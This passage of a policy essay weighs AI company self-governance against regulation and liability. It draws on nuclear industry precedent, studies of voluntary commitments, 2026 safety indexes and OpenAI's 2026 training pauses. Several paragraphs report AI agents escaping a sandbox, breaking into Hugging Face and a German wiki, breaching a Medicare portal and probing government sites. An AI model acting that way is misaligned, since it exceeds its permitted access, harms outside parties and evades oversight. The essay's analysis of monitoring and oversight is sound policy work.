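American nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. The institute sends teams that include experienced staff from other companies to inspect each plant. It grades the plants and shows the results to the industry's chief executives, so a manager whose plant gets a poor grade has to face his peers. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), credits the institute with greatly improving safety. The companies cooperated because another serious accident anywhere could have closed all their plants, which is what Rees's title refers to.

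The institute also had outside backing. The industry's mutual insurer required membership and considered the institute's grades when setting premiums, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant. King and Lenox cite Rees's later description of the commission as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They note that the institute twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

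The Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows how much the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power mattered to the industry's self-regulation. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own oversight body, had criticised the plant for years, but the plant's managers did not change. In 1987 the commission shut the plant down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then wrote a scathing assessment for the owner's board, and the chief executive soon left.

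The institute's inspection reports are a useful precedent for candid records because they are frank and mostly confidential. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court let the commission withhold reports that the institute had given it voluntarily. The reports were kept from the public but still reached people who could punish a badly run plant.

Rees's evidence is a detailed history with no comparison group, because nearly every nuclear operator joined the institute at once. The commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, which makes the institute's effect harder to isolate. The industry was unusually easy to organise. It had few companies, and because regulators set many electricity prices, a plant that spent more on safety seldom lost customers to a cheaper rival. AI also has few leading companies, but they compete fiercely.

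*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) helps to separate self-governance from the outside pressure around it. The study examined which industrial facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 followed through on commitments to regulate themselves. Facilities were more likely to do so if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record of obeying the law.

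Short and Toffel found that close inspection and explicit threats, both forms of external pressure, have different effects. A company may believe in a commitment it volunteers, but if it makes one to escape a penalty, it may lose interest once the danger passes. The same could happen with an AI company that adopts a safety policy during an investigation. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

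### How AI companies score on their promises

The White House obtained voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies in 2023, and Apple signed in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models, protect the weights from theft and report on safety. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them using what each company had published by the end of 2024.

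The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. Scores were particularly low for protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to market them. Only two companies, not including OpenAI, met the standard for giving their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority.

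These scores measure what companies publish, so a company that kept its excellent security secret would get zero for security, though Wang and colleagues accept that some secrecy there is sensible. They also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that undermined it. The scores can't show whether the promises changed anything, either. The companies that signed first averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the second group, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already suited the commitments better. OpenAI had the top score, but its agents still left their test environments in 2026.

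In May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding set of promises at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. They agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. By METR's count, twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, which leaves eight of the 20 signatories without one ten months after the deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), released in July, still urged two of the eight, Mistral and Z.ai, to publish a full framework.

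Companies have a worse record on the promise to stop. According to the same index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which all signed in Seoul, have weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause unilaterally. They face no penalty for this because the Seoul commitments are not legally binding.

For the 2026 AI Safety Index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first with a C+, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives their scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, on a scale where an A is worth 4. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company received higher than a C- for preparing for existential risks.

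The index covers more than the White House study and includes some measures of current harm, but it mostly grades policies and practices. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter rules on AI, although the experts assigned the grades. Four companies did not answer its survey, so it had less information about them, and Mistral objected that the method did not suit a developer of open models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

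The index advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model internally before giving staff broad access to it. That advice looks prescient. The experts had evidence only up to 3 June, and five weeks later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI twice paused important work in 2026 without a court order, which is the strongest recent evidence that an AI company will accept real expense and delay for safety. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. The new security requirements caused significant costs and delays, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Extra monitoring increased the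 computing power needed to run the monitored models by an estimated 20%.

OpenAI's own risk threshold appears to have affected how it monitored Astra, its next model. On 7 August, the company determined from preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its safety framework. It then extended its strictest monitoring to every use of the model that involved tools. Without a written threshold, OpenAI might not have acted on that test result.

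But OpenAI was also under heavy pressure by then, and more arrived before the second pause.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June | Florida sues OpenAI |
| Mid-July | Hugging Face reports the break-in, and OpenAI admits that the agents were its own |
| 2 August | The EU can begin fining developers of general-purpose models |
| 18 August | **OpenAI announces the first pause** |
| Early September | Reuters reveals that OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki |
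| 10 September | OpenAI tells Australia about the breach of its Medicare portal |
| 20 September | **The second pause begins** |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) links the August pause to a model's escape from its sandbox. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that former researchers had issued widely shared warnings and employees had resigned before the September pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already told staff he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies.

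The second pause covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models and lasted until 1 October. According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, it followed the discovery that agents had probed government websites in unexpected ways. OpenAI has since cut off live internet access during its most advanced training.

The timing does not prove that outside pressure caused either pause. Engineers who have just watched their agents break into another company have good reason to pause regardless of the law. But neither pause shows what OpenAI would have done if nobody else had known. A better test would be an expensive pause over a danger that only insiders had noticed, but outsiders would rarely hear about one.

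OpenAI may also have given up less than the announcements suggest. By 11 September it had launched GPT-6 Astra, and Siddiqui reports that demand was so high that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company short of computing power loses less by pausing a training run, because it may be able to use some of the same chips to serve customers.

It is even harder to say whether the pauses reduced harm. After the first pause, OpenAI expected its teams to halt an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious security alert was false. If California is right about the two-hour delay on 20 September, and the rule covered that alert, OpenAI missed its deadline by about an hour and a half, about a month after announcing it. But the run did stop, and without the new monitoring OpenAI might have taken days to notice.

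### What companies can do before governments act

Speed is the best argument for self-governance. OpenAI announced its new controls 11 days after determining that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. In early December, Congress was still considering three bills that would create a federal regulator for advanced AI (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). No legislature could have written rules for Astra in August, so waiting for legislation would have meant running the model without rules.

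Companies also know things about their models that regulators don't. OpenAI's monitoring inspects a model's internal activity each time the model produces a word or part of a word. This requires access to the model and a good understanding of how it works. A regulator could order a company to monitor its models but would currently struggle to specify how.

Voluntary practices can later become law. Anthropic published the first safety framework in 2023, competitors wrote their own, and California, New York and the EU now require something similar. Legislators found it easier to demand a document that most large developers already produced. Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and pursue goals other than minimising legal risk. The history also suggests a limit to what voluntary practices lead to, because the parts of the frameworks that legislators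 made compulsory mostly require companies to describe risks, not to stop work.

Employees can pressure a company to keep its promises. They see test results that the public does not, many could easily find another job, and they can cite a written promise to their managers. Several employees left competitors for Anthropic because they thought it took safety more seriously, so a company that breaks its promises may lose people it cannot easily replace. But this pressure works only if staff are free to speak. The Future of Life Institute's index criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which stops a former employee from criticising the company.

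### Revocable promises, rivals and self-grading

A company can withdraw a voluntary promise when it becomes hard to keep, which is when the public needs it most. Anthropic's commitment to pause lasted from 2023 until February 2026, when its models were approaching the higher thresholds. The commitment may still have done some good by making the company prepare safeguards earlier, but it was no longer in force when Anthropic crossed its threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research.

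Competition makes such reversals likely. On the day OpenAI announced its August slowdown, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted it with Meta's efforts to speed up. If a cautious company loses ground to a less careful one, its restraint may delay a dangerous model only briefly. Companies could solve this by agreeing to slow down together and punishing any that cheat. But King and Lenox point out that antitrust law often limits such punishment, and four subscribers have already sued AI companies over their leaders' public support for slowing down. A government can impose the same limit on every company without this antitrust problem.

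Companies also judge the safety of their own models. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal safety advisers, a power that the index urges the company to remove. Anthropic decides whether its own safety arguments are strong enough. These judgements may still be right, but the people making them work for the company that wants to sell the model. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, which may change some of this.

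On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that combined these objections and called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers cite the dropped commitment to pause. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some signatories want faster AI development, so they do not necessarily agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

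Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, also signed the statement, although his institute's index had ranked Anthropic first four months earlier. These positions are compatible because Anthropic's first-place grade was only a C+. Anthropic had given its main answer to the criticism in February, when it cited competition as a reason for dropping the commitment. The statement may have influenced Anthropic's decision on 30 November to postpone training its next model, but the company had delayed training for safety reasons before.

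### Whether lawsuits make anyone more careful

The weakness of self-governance would matter less if tort liability were no better at preventing harm. Dean Ball, who proposed the safe harbor for certified developers, doubts that liability makes companies take precautions, and some research supports him.

Much of the evidence is about medicine, where state laws and unusual exemptions allow good comparisons. American soldiers on active duty cannot sue over malpractice in military hospitals, but their family members can. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used this difference in *Defensive Medicine* (2019) and found that doctors' immunity reduced the intensity of hospital treatment by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

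Zabinski and Black reached a different conclusion in *The deterrent effect of tort law* (2022). They found that after five states capped some malpractice damages in the early 2000s, preventable hospital injuries there generally increased relative to states that had not changed their laws. A cap leaves some liability in place, whereas soldiers cannot sue at all, so one would expect the military study to find the larger effect. Differences between military and civilian hospitals may explain part of the conflict.

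Liability can also change how careful potential victims are. Since 1994, federal law has barred most suits against makers of small aircraft over planes more than 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok, in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), estimated that the probability of an accident fell by about 13.6% once a plane passed that age, probably because owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer sue the manufacturer. These planes were already built, so the study provides little evidence about whether liability leads to safer designs. Still, a customer using an AI agent has less reason to set a spending cap if they expect to recover any loss from the developer.

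The evidence on motorists suggests that liability deters careless driving. Several states adopted no-fault insurance, under which injured people claim from their own insurer and are less able to sue the other driver. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) found that this reduction in liability increased traffic deaths, although later research by Heaton and Helland found no such effect.

Gary Schwartz reviewed the older evidence in *Reality in the Economic Analysis of Tort Law* (1994) and concluded that liability deters a moderate amount of harm, though less reliably than economists' models predict. The newer studies fit his conclusion fairly well.

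AI companies may respond more strongly to liability than doctors do. A doctor's insurer usually pays the whole award, and premiums often depend more on specialty and location than on the doctor's own record. Anthropic has warned investors that insurance might not cover a catastrophic incident, which would leave the company with more of the loss. AI developers also have lawyers and engineers who can study a verdict and, within days, change a product used by millions of people, which no individual doctor or driver can do.
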